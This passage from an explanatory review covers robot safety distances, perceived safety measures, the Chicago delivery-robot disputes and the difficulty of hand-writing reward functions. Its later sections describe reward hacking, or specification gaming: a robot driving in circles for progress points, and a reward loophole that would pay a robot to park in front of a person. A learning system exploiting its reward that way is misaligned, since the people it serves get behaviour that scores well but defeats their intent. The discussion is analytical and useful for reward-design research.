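Slower software also requires a larger safety margin. For the fast robot, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that reaction times must include the worst-case running time of the software and the update rate of the sensors. A policy that makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, like the parcel robot's, can take almost the whole cycle to detect somebody who appears just after a reading. At 1 m/s, that delay would add about half a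 metre, which is a good reason to have a separate, faster system handle emergency stops.

The formula ensures only that the robot has stopped by the time a person reaches it, and the person can still walk into it. It also relies on a stopped robot being harmless. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026), a report on safety standards for humanoids, explains that a robot that has to balance can fall over when its power is cut. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is preparing a separate standard for balancing industrial robots, ISO 25785-1, and aims to publish it around May 2028.

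### Which standard applies to a robot in a lobby

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), better known as ISO 10218-2, incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. The separation distance is now in a normative annex, so a factory must meet it to comply with the standard. But the standard covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the people allowed in are working adults. It explicitly excludes service robots, consumer products and places open to the public. The formula is still sound engineering advice for a parcel robot in a lobby, but this standard does not require it there.

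The standard for service robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014. The final draft of its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, entered the approval stage in July 2025, and ISO still listed it as unpublished in mid-June 2026. A webinar page from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to a 2026 edition, so anyone who needs to comply should check with ISO. The draft sets its safety requirements by considering the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. Standards for social distance are at an earlier stage. The working group behind HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* has been collecting expert advice on social distance, gaze, gesture and touch.

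### The distances people choose

Without such a standard, robot designers often borrow from the anthropologist Edward Hall. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), he divided the space around a person into four zones.

| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 0.45 m | Partners, close family |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Friends |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Acquaintances, business |
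| Public | Beyond 3.6 m | Speeches, strangers |

Hall based the distances on observing and interviewing healthy, middle-class adults, mostly from the north-eastern United States, and he warned against generalising from them. The distances also describe how people interact with each other, mainly in conversation. Strangers passing in a corridor routinely come within 1.2 metres of each other, and neither minds. A reward function that penalised every entry into the personal zone would penalise this ordinary behaviour.

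In *Close Encounters* (2005), Walters and colleagues found that many adults kept to Hall's zones with a robot, but a sizeable minority came much closer, as they would to an intimate friend. One explanation is that those people saw the robot as an object and so felt no need to keep a social distance. In *Influences on Proxemic Behaviors in Human-Robot Interaction* (2009), Takayama and Pantofaru tested 30 people and found that those who had owned pets or worked with robots needed less space. The comfortable distance may therefore shrink as people get used to a robot, and a distance measured in first encounters could be too large a year later.

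Speed and direction also matter. In *Psychological Effects of Behavior Patterns of a Mobile Personal Robot* (2001), Butler and Agah reported that a direct approach at about 1 m/s made people uncomfortable, while slower approaches bothered them much less. The fast robot above moves at about 1 m/s too, and it stops in time whenever the separation formula is satisfied. In *How May I Serve You?* (2006), Dautenhahn and colleagues had a robot fetch things for seated people. Most disliked it coming straight at them and preferred an approach from the left or right. A single minimum distance doesn't account for speed or direction, though a formula could include both as further terms.

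### Measuring how safe people feel

Researchers usually measure perceived safety with a questionnaire. The best known, Godspeed, has a short scale for it on which people place themselves between pairs of words such as "anxious" and "relaxed". *Safe Spot* (2024), an experiment with dog-like robots, averaged the eight items of an extended version into one score.

*Integrating Perceptions* (2025) asked people about a medical evacuation robot after each of six approaches. One question used a scale from "Unsafe" to "Overly Safe", which is useful because it lets people report that the robot was too cautious. The best score is therefore somewhere below the maximum, whereas on an ordinary safety scale a robot that stops ten metres away can get the top score.

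People answer questionnaires after they have had time to reflect. *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (2024) therefore recorded heart activity and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, to track stress during the encounter. *SRL Proxemics* (2026) used skin conductance to study wearable robotic limbs, looking for a peak one to five seconds after each phase of movement. These signals are fast but ambiguous, since skin conductance also rises when people are excited or surprised.

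Researchers can also measure whether people step away from the robot. In *Safe Spot*, trackers on the participant's waist and the robot's back recorded both positions ten times a second. This measure doesn't rely on participants to report how they feel, but it can be hard to interpret, because someone who steps aside may be frightened or just polite.

There is no strong reason to expect skin responses and questionnaire answers to agree closely. A person can flinch and then report ten minutes later that the robot was fine, and both measurements would be accurate because they describe different moments. *SRL Proxemics* treats skin responses as evidence about quick local reactions and questionnaires as evidence about later judgement. The quick reaction probably matters more for a parcel robot that passes hundreds of strangers a day, while the later judgement may decide whether an owner keeps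 a home robot.

A harder problem for human feedback methods is that feeling safe with a behaviour may differ from preferring it. In *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge, 2020), 36 people played with a small ball-shaped robot on a table. The robot behaved in three similar ways, and participants filled in questionnaires after each. At the end they said which version they would choose to meet again. The researchers then checked whether people chose the version they had scored highest on each scale.

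| Scale | Usable answers | Share of uncertainty about the choice that the scale removed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 29 | 17.8% | 0.033 |
| Competence | 28 | 13.5% | 0.007 |
| Perceived safety | 13 | 2.0% | 0.635 |

Perceived safety barely predicted which version people preferred. But of the 31 people who stated a preference, 18 had no single version that they rated safest, as one would expect if a toy on a table frightened nobody. With only 13 answers left, the test had little chance of finding a link. The result is therefore weak evidence about a heavy robot in a corridor. The researchers also dropped one of the safety scale's three items, which ran from "quiescent" to "surprised", because it conflicted with the other two.

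Participants rated one version as significantly less uncomfortable than the other two, yet 11 people chose it and 13 chose one of the versions with worse discomfort scores. Asking "which of these is better?" may therefore measure which robot is more interesting. If the aim is a robot that feels safe, it is probably better to ask raters directly how safe it feels.

### Why hard limits belong outside the reward

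All of this supports a division of labour, in which engineers fix the limits that prevent injury and people's judgements shape only the behaviour inside them. A large enough reward can outweigh any penalty, as with the comfort limits in the previous section, but a constraint rules the behaviour out:

$$\text{maximise the expected return} \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_t \ge S_p \text{ while the robot is moving},$$

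where $d_t$ is the gap between the robot and the nearest person.

Engineers can enforce such a limit with a shield, a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out. For the fast robot, assuming steady braking and ignoring the sensor terms, the required distance at speed $v$ is about $0.16 + 0.58v + 0.15v^2$ metres. If someone is 0.6 metres away, the shield blocks every command above roughly 0.65 m/s, and the policy can choose any of the others.

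*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields in a toy grid world with pools of lava. Software built a model of the world, computed the risk of every action in every state, and hid the risky actions from the learner. Without a shield, the learner collected a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training, while with one it fell in only a few times. The grid world is a favourable case because the software has a complete model of it, and no such model exists for a lobby. A rule based on stopping distance needs much less information, mainly the distance between the robot and a person and the fastest speed at which people might walk.

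The other argument for constraints is that raters cannot see a stopping distance. Most people shown videos of the two robots at the start of this section would probably choose the slow, padded one, because the videos wouldn't show its weak brakes. More raters wouldn't help, since they would all lack the same information.

A shield that intervenes late can itself frighten people. A robot that stops from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds decelerates at 3.3 m/s², which looks like a near miss to a bystander. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on driver assistance in motor racing, warns that unpredictable and opaque interventions can reduce a driver's trust in the system. The learned policy should therefore slow the robot early enough that the shield rarely has to act.

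### The robot that blocks the way

The main objection to generous limits is that they make a robot useless or even obstructive. Suppose the fast robot, 0.4 metres wide, meets somebody standing against the wall of a corridor 2 metres wide. If the person takes up half a metre, the largest possible gap is 1.1 metres. With the 0.95 metres of sensor allowances from the earlier example, the required distance never falls below 1.11 metres, even when the robot moves very slowly. The robot waits until the person leaves, and meanwhile it obstructs everybody else, including anyone in a wheelchair.

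Trautman and Krause named the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). In a dense crowd, a cautious planner stops the robot because every path forward might lead to a collision, even where a person would get through. They argued that better predictions of each pedestrian would not solve the problem. People get through crowds because they make room for one another, and a planner that does not account for this will not find a way through.

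The margin need not be fixed, because ISO/TS 15066 allows engineers to compute it from the measured speeds of the robot and the person. The person in the corridor is standing still, so $S_h$ falls to zero, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s needs only 1.04 metres and can pass. The weakness is that a standing person can start walking. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe an experiment by Scalera and colleagues in which safety zones that changed size with speed cut the time for a shared sorting task by 10 per cent. They also describe a proposal to let a robot keep moving close to a worker, with limits on its force, and halt only on contact. That is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of injury, but a stranger in a lobby may not like being touched by a robot, however gently.

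Relying on people to make room is risky, because some will be looking at a phone and some can't see the robot. A planner can assume people will make room when it chooses a route, as long as the stopping rule doesn't depend on them moving.

### Letting people set the margin

*Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Pek and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to learn the safety margin. The researchers argued that formal guarantees restrict a robot too much because they assume that everything around it behaves like an adversary. Their method trains a policy inside a shield, shows people examples of its behavior, and uses their ratings to adjust the shield before training again.

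*Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, a lecture by Pek (2022), describes a method for adjusting a robot's settings based on people's ratings. For a robot moving among people, the setting is the minimum distance it keeps from a person. People rate the robot on a scale from "very unsafe" through "fine" to "very safe". A rating of "very unsafe" increases the distance, "fine" leaves it unchanged, and "very safe" reduces it. The method is meant to produce a robot that people find acceptable, so it treats one that everyone rates "very safe" as too cautious.

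The software fits a bell curve to the ratings, draws $n$ samples from it, and combines them with its previous estimate. If the old estimate has mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\sigma_\theta^2$, and the samples have mean $\bar{x}$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the new values are

$$\hat\sigma_\theta^2 = \frac{1}{n/\sigma^2 + 1/\sigma_\theta^2}, \qquad \hat\mu_\theta = \hat\sigma_\theta^2\left(\frac{\mu_\theta}{\sigma_\theta^2} + \frac{n\bar{x}}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

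Suppose the old estimate is 0.6 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, and ten samples average 0.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3. The new estimate is 0.84 metres, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Training and rating continue until the estimate settles. Oddly, drawing more samples reduces the estimate's standard deviation even if no more people have answered.

Marta and colleagues ran two user studies with the navigating robot and report that the method settled on policies people perceived as safe. In a separate test with simulated raters on a simulated lunar lander, the method still converged when half of the feedback was random, though more slowly. Shared mistakes, such as all the raters trusting a robot with weak brakes, do not cancel out the way random errors tend to.

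*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) also keeps safety as a constraint, but learns the whole rule from people's labels of "safe" or "unsafe". The paper argues that people find these labels more intuitive than numerical scores and give them more consistently. Labels are useful when a limit is hard to write down but violations are easy to see, as when a robot drives between two people who are talking. They are less useful for stopping distance, because a formula already exists and raters can't judge the brakes by watching.

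A robot can satisfy both kinds of limit by keeping the larger of two distances, the one it needs to stop and the one people have asked for. If people ask for 1.2 metres from the fast robot, which needs 0.89 metres to stop, it keeps 1.2 metres. If they are happy with 0.6 metres from the padded robot, it still keeps the 3.91 metres it needs to stop.

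## Social acceptability when a robot moves among people

A robot can keep a safe distance from everybody on a pavement and still be unwelcome there. In the November 2025 CBS News report *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, Chicago resident Josh Robertson describes meeting a food-delivery robot while out walking with his family. It came towards them with its headlights shining, and "we instinctively got out of its way", he says. The robot didn't hit anyone, but Robertson objected to pedestrians having to make way for a vehicle in a space meant for them.

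Social acceptability is how appropriate to the situation people sharing a space with a robot judge its behaviour to be. Their judgement depends on things the robot's sensors don't record, such as whose space it is and what the robot is there to do.

### The dispute over pavement robots

Two companies, Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, run delivery robots in Chicago under a pilot programme that ends in May 2027 unless the city council extends it. Robertson started a petition asking the city to pause the pilot, publish its findings on safety and accessibility, and hold a public hearing. It had over 800 signatures in November 2025 and about 3,500 by February 2026. The most common complaint was that robots obstructed people, for example by stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing. Robertson said this had affected people with wheelchairs, walkers and crutches. Part of the dispute is about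 physical safety, because there have also been injuries. One man turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and needed stitches after hitting his eyelid on its flag.

In early 2026 Daniel La Spata, who represents Chicago's 1st Ward, asked residents whether delivery robots should cover more of the ward. Nearly 84 per cent of the more than 750 responses were strongly opposed, according to CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East*. People with strong feelings are the most likely to answer such a survey, so the percentage is a poor estimate of what the average resident thinks. La Spata refused the expansion but let Coco stay in the part of the ward it already served, according to Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*.

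The operators' replies were mostly about safety and choice. Both companies told CBS News that their robots go no faster than 5 miles per hour (2.2 m/s) and slow down near pedestrians. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions* (2026), Vignesh Ram of Serve said that a robot carries 1/3,000th of the kinetic energy of a car. This is a fair point about how badly a robot could injure somebody, but it doesn't address complaints about who has to give way. Another Serve representative called robot delivery an option rather than a mandate, which is true for customers but not for bystanders on the pavement.

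Toronto banned delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes in 2021, and Glendale, next to Los Angeles, imposed a moratorium in 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026) adds that Chicago banned further expansion. That seems too strong, since CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* describes Serve later adding neighbourhoods there. Miami-Dade County drafted rules for a vote due on 17 November 2026. According to WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026), they would limit robots to 8 miles per hour on pavements, require them to yield to pedestrians, and prohibit them from standing idle for more than 30 minutes.

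Some critics object to the robots' cameras or to the loss of delivery jobs, so changing how the robots move would not satisfy everyone. Carlotta Trevino, who lives in Lakeview East, praised the robots because "they stop for you, they move out of the way", and said their only fault was taking somebody's job. La Spata's survey asked whether more robots should come, so it doesn't measure how well they drive.

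### Who gave way

The companies already have written rules for yielding. A Coco robot matches the walking speed of pedestrians in front of it, according to WTOP's *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (2026). It also lowers its top speed when somebody steps inside a virtual buffer around it, and stops if they come too close.

This rule is sensible for avoiding collisions, but on a busy pavement it can leave the robot blocking the way, as a generous safety margin does in a corridor. If a family steps aside before entering the buffer, the rule also doesn't make the robot slow down, and the robot's log records no problem.

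Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are heading straight towards each other. In one run the robot moves a metre to the side, and in another the pedestrian does. Neither run has a collision, and the closest distance is the same in both. But when the pedestrian moves, the robot takes a shorter, straighter path and arrives sooner. A formula based on closest distance, path length and time would therefore give that run a higher score, even though it is the one people complain about.

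Training in simulation could make this worse if the simulated pedestrians step aside for the robot, because a policy can then learn to drive straight at people as an efficient way to clear a path. The simulated pedestrians used by Van Der Meer and colleagues do not step aside.

A robot that is acceptable on its own can also be a nuisance in a group. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the company Coco apologises and explains that several of its robots rerouted at the same moment as they left their station and ended up clustered on the pavement. A reward function that scores each robot separately would not capture this problem.

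### Comfort, politeness and legibility

Comfort is about how one person feels, while acceptability also depends on how the robot affects everyone else. Someone on a bench may be comfortable beside a robot parked across a wheelchair ramp, but most people would still say it shouldn't be there. Conversely, a heavy hospital trolley going past at speed may make visitors tense, but few would call it inappropriate if a patient were waiting for it.

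Politeness means following conventions for showing consideration, such as letting others through a door first or not passing between two people who are talking. It usually makes a robot more acceptable, but a robot that repeatedly blocks a fire exit is unacceptable even if it apologises each time.

Legibility is how easily people can read the robot's intention from the way it moves. Suppose the parcel robot, driving at 1 m/s, has to turn aside for somebody walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. If it turns when they are 6 metres apart, the person has 2.5 seconds to see which way it is going, but if it turns at 2 metres, they have only 0.8 seconds. The robot can pass equally close in both cases, but the late turn leaves the person guessing and perhaps dodging the same way. Legibility isn't enough for acceptability either. Robertson's family seem to have moved because they understood quite well where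 the robot was heading.

Researchers often split acceptability into narrower questions that people can answer. Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, used four.

| Survey scale | What people rated |
|---|---|
| Unobtrusiveness | Whether the robot moves around without people noticing it |
| Friendliness | How much the robot's path disturbs people socially |
| Smoothness | How smooth the path is |
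| Avoidance foresight | Whether the robot adjusts early to avoid a possible collision |

Avoidance foresight is the closest of these to legibility, since a robot that adjusts early gives people more time to see where it is going. But a robot can adjust early without being legible if the turn is too slight for anyone to notice. Unobtrusiveness is a questionable aim when some bystanders can't see the robot and need to hear it.

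### The same path on a different errand

Whether people approve of a robot's path can depend on why the robot is taking it. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that passes bystanders at high speed. This is more appropriate when the robot is carrying urgent medical equipment than when it is returning to its charger, though the path may be identical. Entering someone's personal space is also normally a fault, but a robot has to do it to hand them something.

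Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues built SocNavData2026, a dataset of human ratings of robot trajectories. Raters watched a video of a trajectory, read a short description of the robot's task, and moved a slider from "extremely bad" (0) to "extremely good" (1). Software generated the descriptions at random, so the same trajectory could appear with different tasks. The researchers then trained a neural network, SN26, to predict the scores.

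The researchers used a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to turn each description into ten numbers that a network can use. They asked it to rate the task from 0 to 100 on qualities such as urgency, risk, the distance to keep from people, and how justified bumping into a person would be. SN26 takes these ratings and the robot's movements as input.

To see what the network had learned, the researchers had it score 101 simulated trajectories that passed one or more people at various distances and at speeds from 0.2 to 1.6 m/s. They repeated the test for four errands. When the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher because it had detected a fire, the slowest speed scored close to zero on every path, and passing close to people lowered the score less. When it was carrying samples of a deadly virus, or fragile objects in a hospital, the fastest speed and the closest passes lowered the score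 more than on the other errands. For an office robot checking who was in that day, going slowly mattered less.

These scores come from the network, not from people, and the claim that they match human expectations rests on the researchers' own sense of what is reasonable. A second test gives weaker evidence that context has much effect on SN26's predictions. Their average error on new trajectories was 0.160 with all inputs, 0.162 without those for urgency and preferred speed, 0.161 without those for risk, and 0.190 without those for collisions.

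Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues blame inconsistent numbers from the language model. Another possible explanation is that the groups of context inputs overlap, so when one is missing the others may make up for it. Raters may also have paid more attention to the video than to the sentence beside it. One could check by showing people the same path with two different errands and measuring how much their slider ratings change.

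The raters had read what the robot's errand was, but somebody in a hospital corridor sees only a fast robot. Ambulances have sirens and lights partly to show that they are on an urgent call. A robot that adapts its behavior to its errand may also have to display the errand, or bystanders will judge it as if the errand were not urgent.

### Who rated the robots in SocNavData2026

The dataset began with 4,427 trajectories, of which 182 came from real robots. The researchers recorded 109 of those in a furnished room at Aston University and took 73 from an older dataset. The other 4,245 came from simulators, which let them include dangerous driving without putting anyone at risk. They increased the total to 7,472 by removing some or all of the walls from the scenes.

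49 people supplied 6,481 ratings. Each survey included the same 15 control questions, five of which appeared twice, so the researchers could check whether raters agreed with themselves and with one another. They measured agreement with the quadratic weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is how often one set of answers gives score $i$ while the other gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen if the two were unrelated. Large disagreements count much more than small ones. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce.

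The researchers first dropped the 15 people who had not answered all the control questions, which left 34. They then removed eight whose own answers were too inconsistent (a kappa below 0.1) and six whose answers were too far from the average opinion (below 0.2). That should leave 20, but the paper reports 22. Two people may have failed both tests, though the wording suggests that the six were in addition to the eight. The discrepancy is too small to affect the results much. The larger concern is that fewer than half of the original raters remain, and that some were removed for disagreeing with the majority, which raises the question of whose views should count.

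The paper reports 4,402 scored trajectories from the remaining raters. This number probably counts ratings rather than distinct trajectories, because every rater answered the same control questions. That is about 200 ratings per rater, and presumably only one or two people scored most trajectories.

### Written metrics against the learned one

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues compared SN26 and common written metrics with people's scores on trajectories held out of training. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship fits a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures only how well the two rankings agree. Some of the results follow.

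| Metric | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the run spent within 0.4 m of a person | −0.316 | −0.422 |
| Share of the run spent within 0.6 m | −0.271 | −0.341 |
| Share of the run spent within 0.8 m | −0.184 | −0.252 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 | −0.374 |
| Closest distance to a person | 0.009 | 0.397 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| Path efficiency | 0.105 | 0.050 |
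| SN26 | 0.797 | 0.684 |

In a straight-line fit, intrusion into personal space accounts for between 3 and 10 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the threshold, and SN26 accounts for about 64 per cent. These percentages are squared Pearson correlations.

The comparison favors SN26, however, because each written metric is tested alone, while SN26 takes nearly all of them as inputs, including collisions, intrusions and whether the robot arrived. A weighted sum of the written metrics would be a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't test one. If reaching the goal and colliding with people were uncorrelated, the best weighted sum of those two metrics would correlate with the scores at about 0.53. They probably overlap, which would lower that figure, but adding a dozen other metrics could raise it. It is therefore unclear how much of SN26's advantage comes from learning something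 that engineers couldn't have written down.

The two correlations for closest distance show how a formula can fail because of its shape. The straight-line correlation is practically zero, but the rank correlation is among the strongest in the table. This is probably because an extra 30 centimetres matters a great deal when the robot is right next to someone and not at all when it is across the room. A penalty that rises steeply at short range and then levels off would probably do much better than one proportional to distance.

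SN26's 0.80 also comes from test data that closely resembles its training data. The researchers split the data at random by trajectory, so the same small group of people almost certainly scored both the training and test data. All the scenes are indoor areas with sides of 6 to 10 metres, and the robot's only task is to reach a destination. The test doesn't show how SN26 would score a robot on a Chicago pavement, or whether another group of raters would agree with it.

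The mixture of good and terrible driving also makes the scores easier to predict. Many of the simulated runs are bad on purpose, and it is easy to give a collision a low score. Among robots that have passed basic safety checks, where acceptability is the remaining question, the scores would vary less and the correlation would probably fall.

On the control questions, which the researchers also kept out of training, SN26 differed from the average score by only 0.053. This suggests that much of its error elsewhere comes from disagreement between individual raters, which no metric could predict. But there were only 15 control questions, and the selection favoured raters who agreed with the average on them.

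### Ratings of a real robot

Trepella and colleagues used far fewer trajectories, but all of them came from a physical robot moving among people. They drove a Jackal, a four-wheeled research robot, at up to 0.6 m/s through a laboratory area of 4 by 5 metres, while a motion-capture system tracked everybody's position. In the eight scenarios, the robot passed or overtook a person in a corridor, crossed the paths of two or three people, met somebody round a blind corner, or had a curious person follow it and get in its way. They ran each scenario three times with different controller settings, for 24 runs in total.

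Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France then rated animations of the runs from 1 to 5 on the four scales in the earlier table. In every scenario, their scores differed significantly between the three runs, so they could tell the controllers apart.

The researchers compared these scores with 11 written metrics. Five of them tracked at least one of the human scales, by both of the rank correlations they used:

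- The average distance to the nearest person and the time spent in Hall's intimate and social zones went with unobtrusiveness, friendliness and avoidance foresight.
- The robot's average speed went with avoidance foresight but not with friendliness.
- Time to the goal was the only metric sufficiently related to smoothness.

Path length and cumulative heading change (the total angle through which the robot turns) were of little use. The researchers had expected heading change to reflect smoothness. This result is weak evidence that smoothness is hard to measure, because none of the 11 metrics was jerk or acceleration.

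They also used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a chance match, to test whether the metrics sorted the runs into the same two groups as the human scores. The index was −0.04 with all 11 metrics and 0.54 with the best subset, which combined speed, distance, time in the intimate and personal zones, and a quantity called social work. But the best of $2^{11}-1 = 2{,}047$ possible subsets will look good on 24 runs partly by luck, so it should be tested on new runs before anyone relies on it.

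The correlations have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Eleven metrics and four scales make 44 pairs, so about two would pass a 5 per cent significance test even if nothing were related. The researchers also rescaled each metric within its scenario, so that the best of the three runs got 1, but left the human scores as they were. If people rated a whole scenario low, the metrics couldn't reflect that, which may have weakened real correlations.

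The findings about distance are more convincing because they appear in both studies. Rankings by distance from people matched human judgement moderately well, while rankings by path length or amount of turning hardly matched it. A distance term is therefore a reasonable start for a written reward, though it leaves most of the human judgement unexplained.

Trepella and colleagues also suggest that people judge a run harshly when it is only partly considerate, especially in complicated scenes. If so, reward functions that add up small amounts over time fit these judgements poorly. A robot that behaves perfectly for 19 seconds and cuts somebody off in the twentieth would still get a high total, but a person may remember mainly the last second. A penalty on the worst moment of a run would match such judgements more closely.

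Raters in both studies saw the robot from above, a view that makes speeds and distances clear but doesn't convey what it is like to have the robot come towards you. It also leaves out details like the headlights Robertson complained about, because the robot appears only as a shape on a floor plan.

None of the metrics in either study directly measures who gave way. Social work comes closest. It uses a model in which people and robots push one another away as they approach:

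$$SW = W_r + \sum_i W_{p,i},$$

where $W_r$ adds up the forces on the robot from people and obstacles, and $W_{p,i}$ the forces from the robot on pedestrian $i$. It did not track any single human scale. But the forces come from a formula, so social work is an estimate of how much the robot ought to disturb people. Trepella's motion-capture recordings would allow a more direct measure, namely how far each person strayed from the path they would otherwise have taken.

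Other researchers have tried to minimise this kind of disturbance. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues object that the measure depends on how many people are present and ignores the robot's errand. Dividing by the number of people who pass would deal with the first objection. The second is harder because the errand affects whether it is reasonable to expect people to step aside. They can reasonably be asked to do so for a robot carrying a defibrillator, but the petition started because they had to make way for other people's lunches.

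## Can these objectives be written by hand?

Engineers could give a pavement robot a penalty for making people step aside, and lower it when the robot is carrying a defibrillator. They could go on adding terms like this for years, and it isn't obvious whether the formula would ever match people's judgement. The argument that it wouldn't has four premises:

- Some of what matters is missing from the variables that the reward function uses.
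- The right trade-off between those variables depends on the situation and the person.
- A strong optimiser exploits any difference between a proxy and the aim behind it.
- Designers tune rewards by trial and error against their own learning algorithm, so a reward that works for one robot may fail on the next.

Some people conclude from this that nobody can write a working reward for comfort or social acceptability. Others draw the weaker conclusion that it can be done, but takes more work than asking people to judge behaviour, and that the resulting reward transfers poorly to new robots and places.

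### Missing variables

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) illustrates the first premise with a robot whose reward depends on the type of terrain it crosses. Lava is new to the terrain-recognition software, which classifies it arbitrarily, so the robot may drive into it.

A safe ride can still be uncomfortable. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe passengers whose driver brakes later than they would like. The driver has seen the hazard and stops in time, but the passengers don't know this at first and are briefly afraid. A reward that scores only progress and collisions would not penalize this stop.

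An engineer who hears about the problem may be able to fix it by adding a variable, such as the time left before impact when braking begins. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) offers some support for this. In that study, a language model revised rewards written by experts, and the revised rewards worked better on every task tried. The paper suggests that designers usually know which variables matter but combine them poorly. However, the tasks involved simulated robot hands, where the relevant variables are mostly positions and angles. Those are easier to foresee than people's objections to a delivery robot's headlights.

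Learning the reward from people doesn't automatically solve this problem either. As Knox and colleagues point out, traditional methods learn only how much weight to give variables that an engineer has already chosen. A neural network might find its own variables in raw sensor data, but it can't detect a whining motor from lidar readings, because lidar doesn't record sound.

### Two paths and an emergency

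Suppose a robot can take one of two paths through a lobby. Path A takes 8 seconds and involves 0.5 units of intrusion into somebody's space. Path B takes 12 seconds and involves none. The reward is

$$r = -\text{time} - w \times \text{intrusion},$$

so A scores $-8 - 0.5w$ and B scores $-12$. Path A wins if $w$ is below 8, and B wins if $w$ is above 8. If people want A in an emergency and B the rest of the time, no single value of $w$ gives them both.

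The original formula failed because it had no variable for urgency, which is easy to add. Let $u$ be 1 in an emergency and 0 otherwise, and set $w = 12 - 8u$. In an emergency the weight is 4, so A scores −10 and beats B. Otherwise the weight is 12, so A scores −14 and loses. A reward learned from people's comparisons would fail in the same way without such a variable.

In a real building, the weight might also depend on whether the corridor is narrow, whether it is night on a hospital ward, or whether the person ahead uses a walking frame. With ten such yes-or-no variables, a designer needs 11 numbers if each variable shifts the weight by a fixed amount, or $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ if every combination needs its own weight. The number needed in practice is probably much closer to 11, since most combinations are rare or unremarkable, but some variables do interact. For example, an emergency may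 justify passing close to most people, but not to someone who could fall over.

The robot also needs a value for each variable. Whoever sent it can supply the urgency of its errand, but it would have to recognise a walking frame itself. Knox and colleagues discuss a passenger travelling to a drug store, who may need urgent medication or may just want a snack. A self-driving car can't detect which, though the passenger could say that the trip is important.

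Disagreement between people is harder to resolve. If two people in the same lobby want the robot to take different paths during the same emergency, describing the emergency in more detail will not help. The robot has to know who each person is, or somebody has to decide whose preference counts.

### Exploiting a proxy

A proxy can track comfort well across ordinary behaviour but stop tracking it once a robot is trained to maximise the proxy. For example, if a reward adds points for every metre of progress but subtracts none for moving away from the goal, a robot may score highest by driving in circles. DeepMind (2020) calls this specification gaming and blames the specification, since the learning algorithm has done what it was built to do. Knox and colleagues cite a milder case from a study using a racing simulator, in which a car was rewarded for staying near the centre of the track and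 stayed there even when another line would have been better.

The reward in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) has a loophole that lets a robot gain points by parking in front of somebody who is standing still. It rewards the robot for stopping when a person is in front of it and closer than 1.5 metres, and the reward grows as the person gets closer, up to 0.1 per step. At 0.75 metres, the robot earns 0.05 per step and loses only 0.02 for taking time, so it gains 0.03. Over the limit of 500 steps, this adds up to 15 points, of which 6 remain after the penalty for running out of time.

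The trained robot doesn't do this. It ran out of time in only 0.7 per cent of test runs, presumably because reaching the goal is worth more. This is the best reply to the premise about exploitation, because a difference between proxy and aim does harm only if the highest-scoring behaviour takes advantage of it. Engineers can also watch the trained robot and correct its faults, as they did when aibo learned to stand still instead of walking quietly. This works well for a robot that drives in circles, but an engineer may not notice one that passes people slightly closer than they would like.

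### Tuning by trial and error

Trial and error is the normal way to design a reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 per cent had used it for their most recent reward. There is nothing wrong with the method in itself, but a reward tuned against one learning algorithm may not work with another, or may not describe the task at all.

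Booth and colleagues tested both possibilities in a simple game on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The player must be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible, but can eat only when not thirsty. A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

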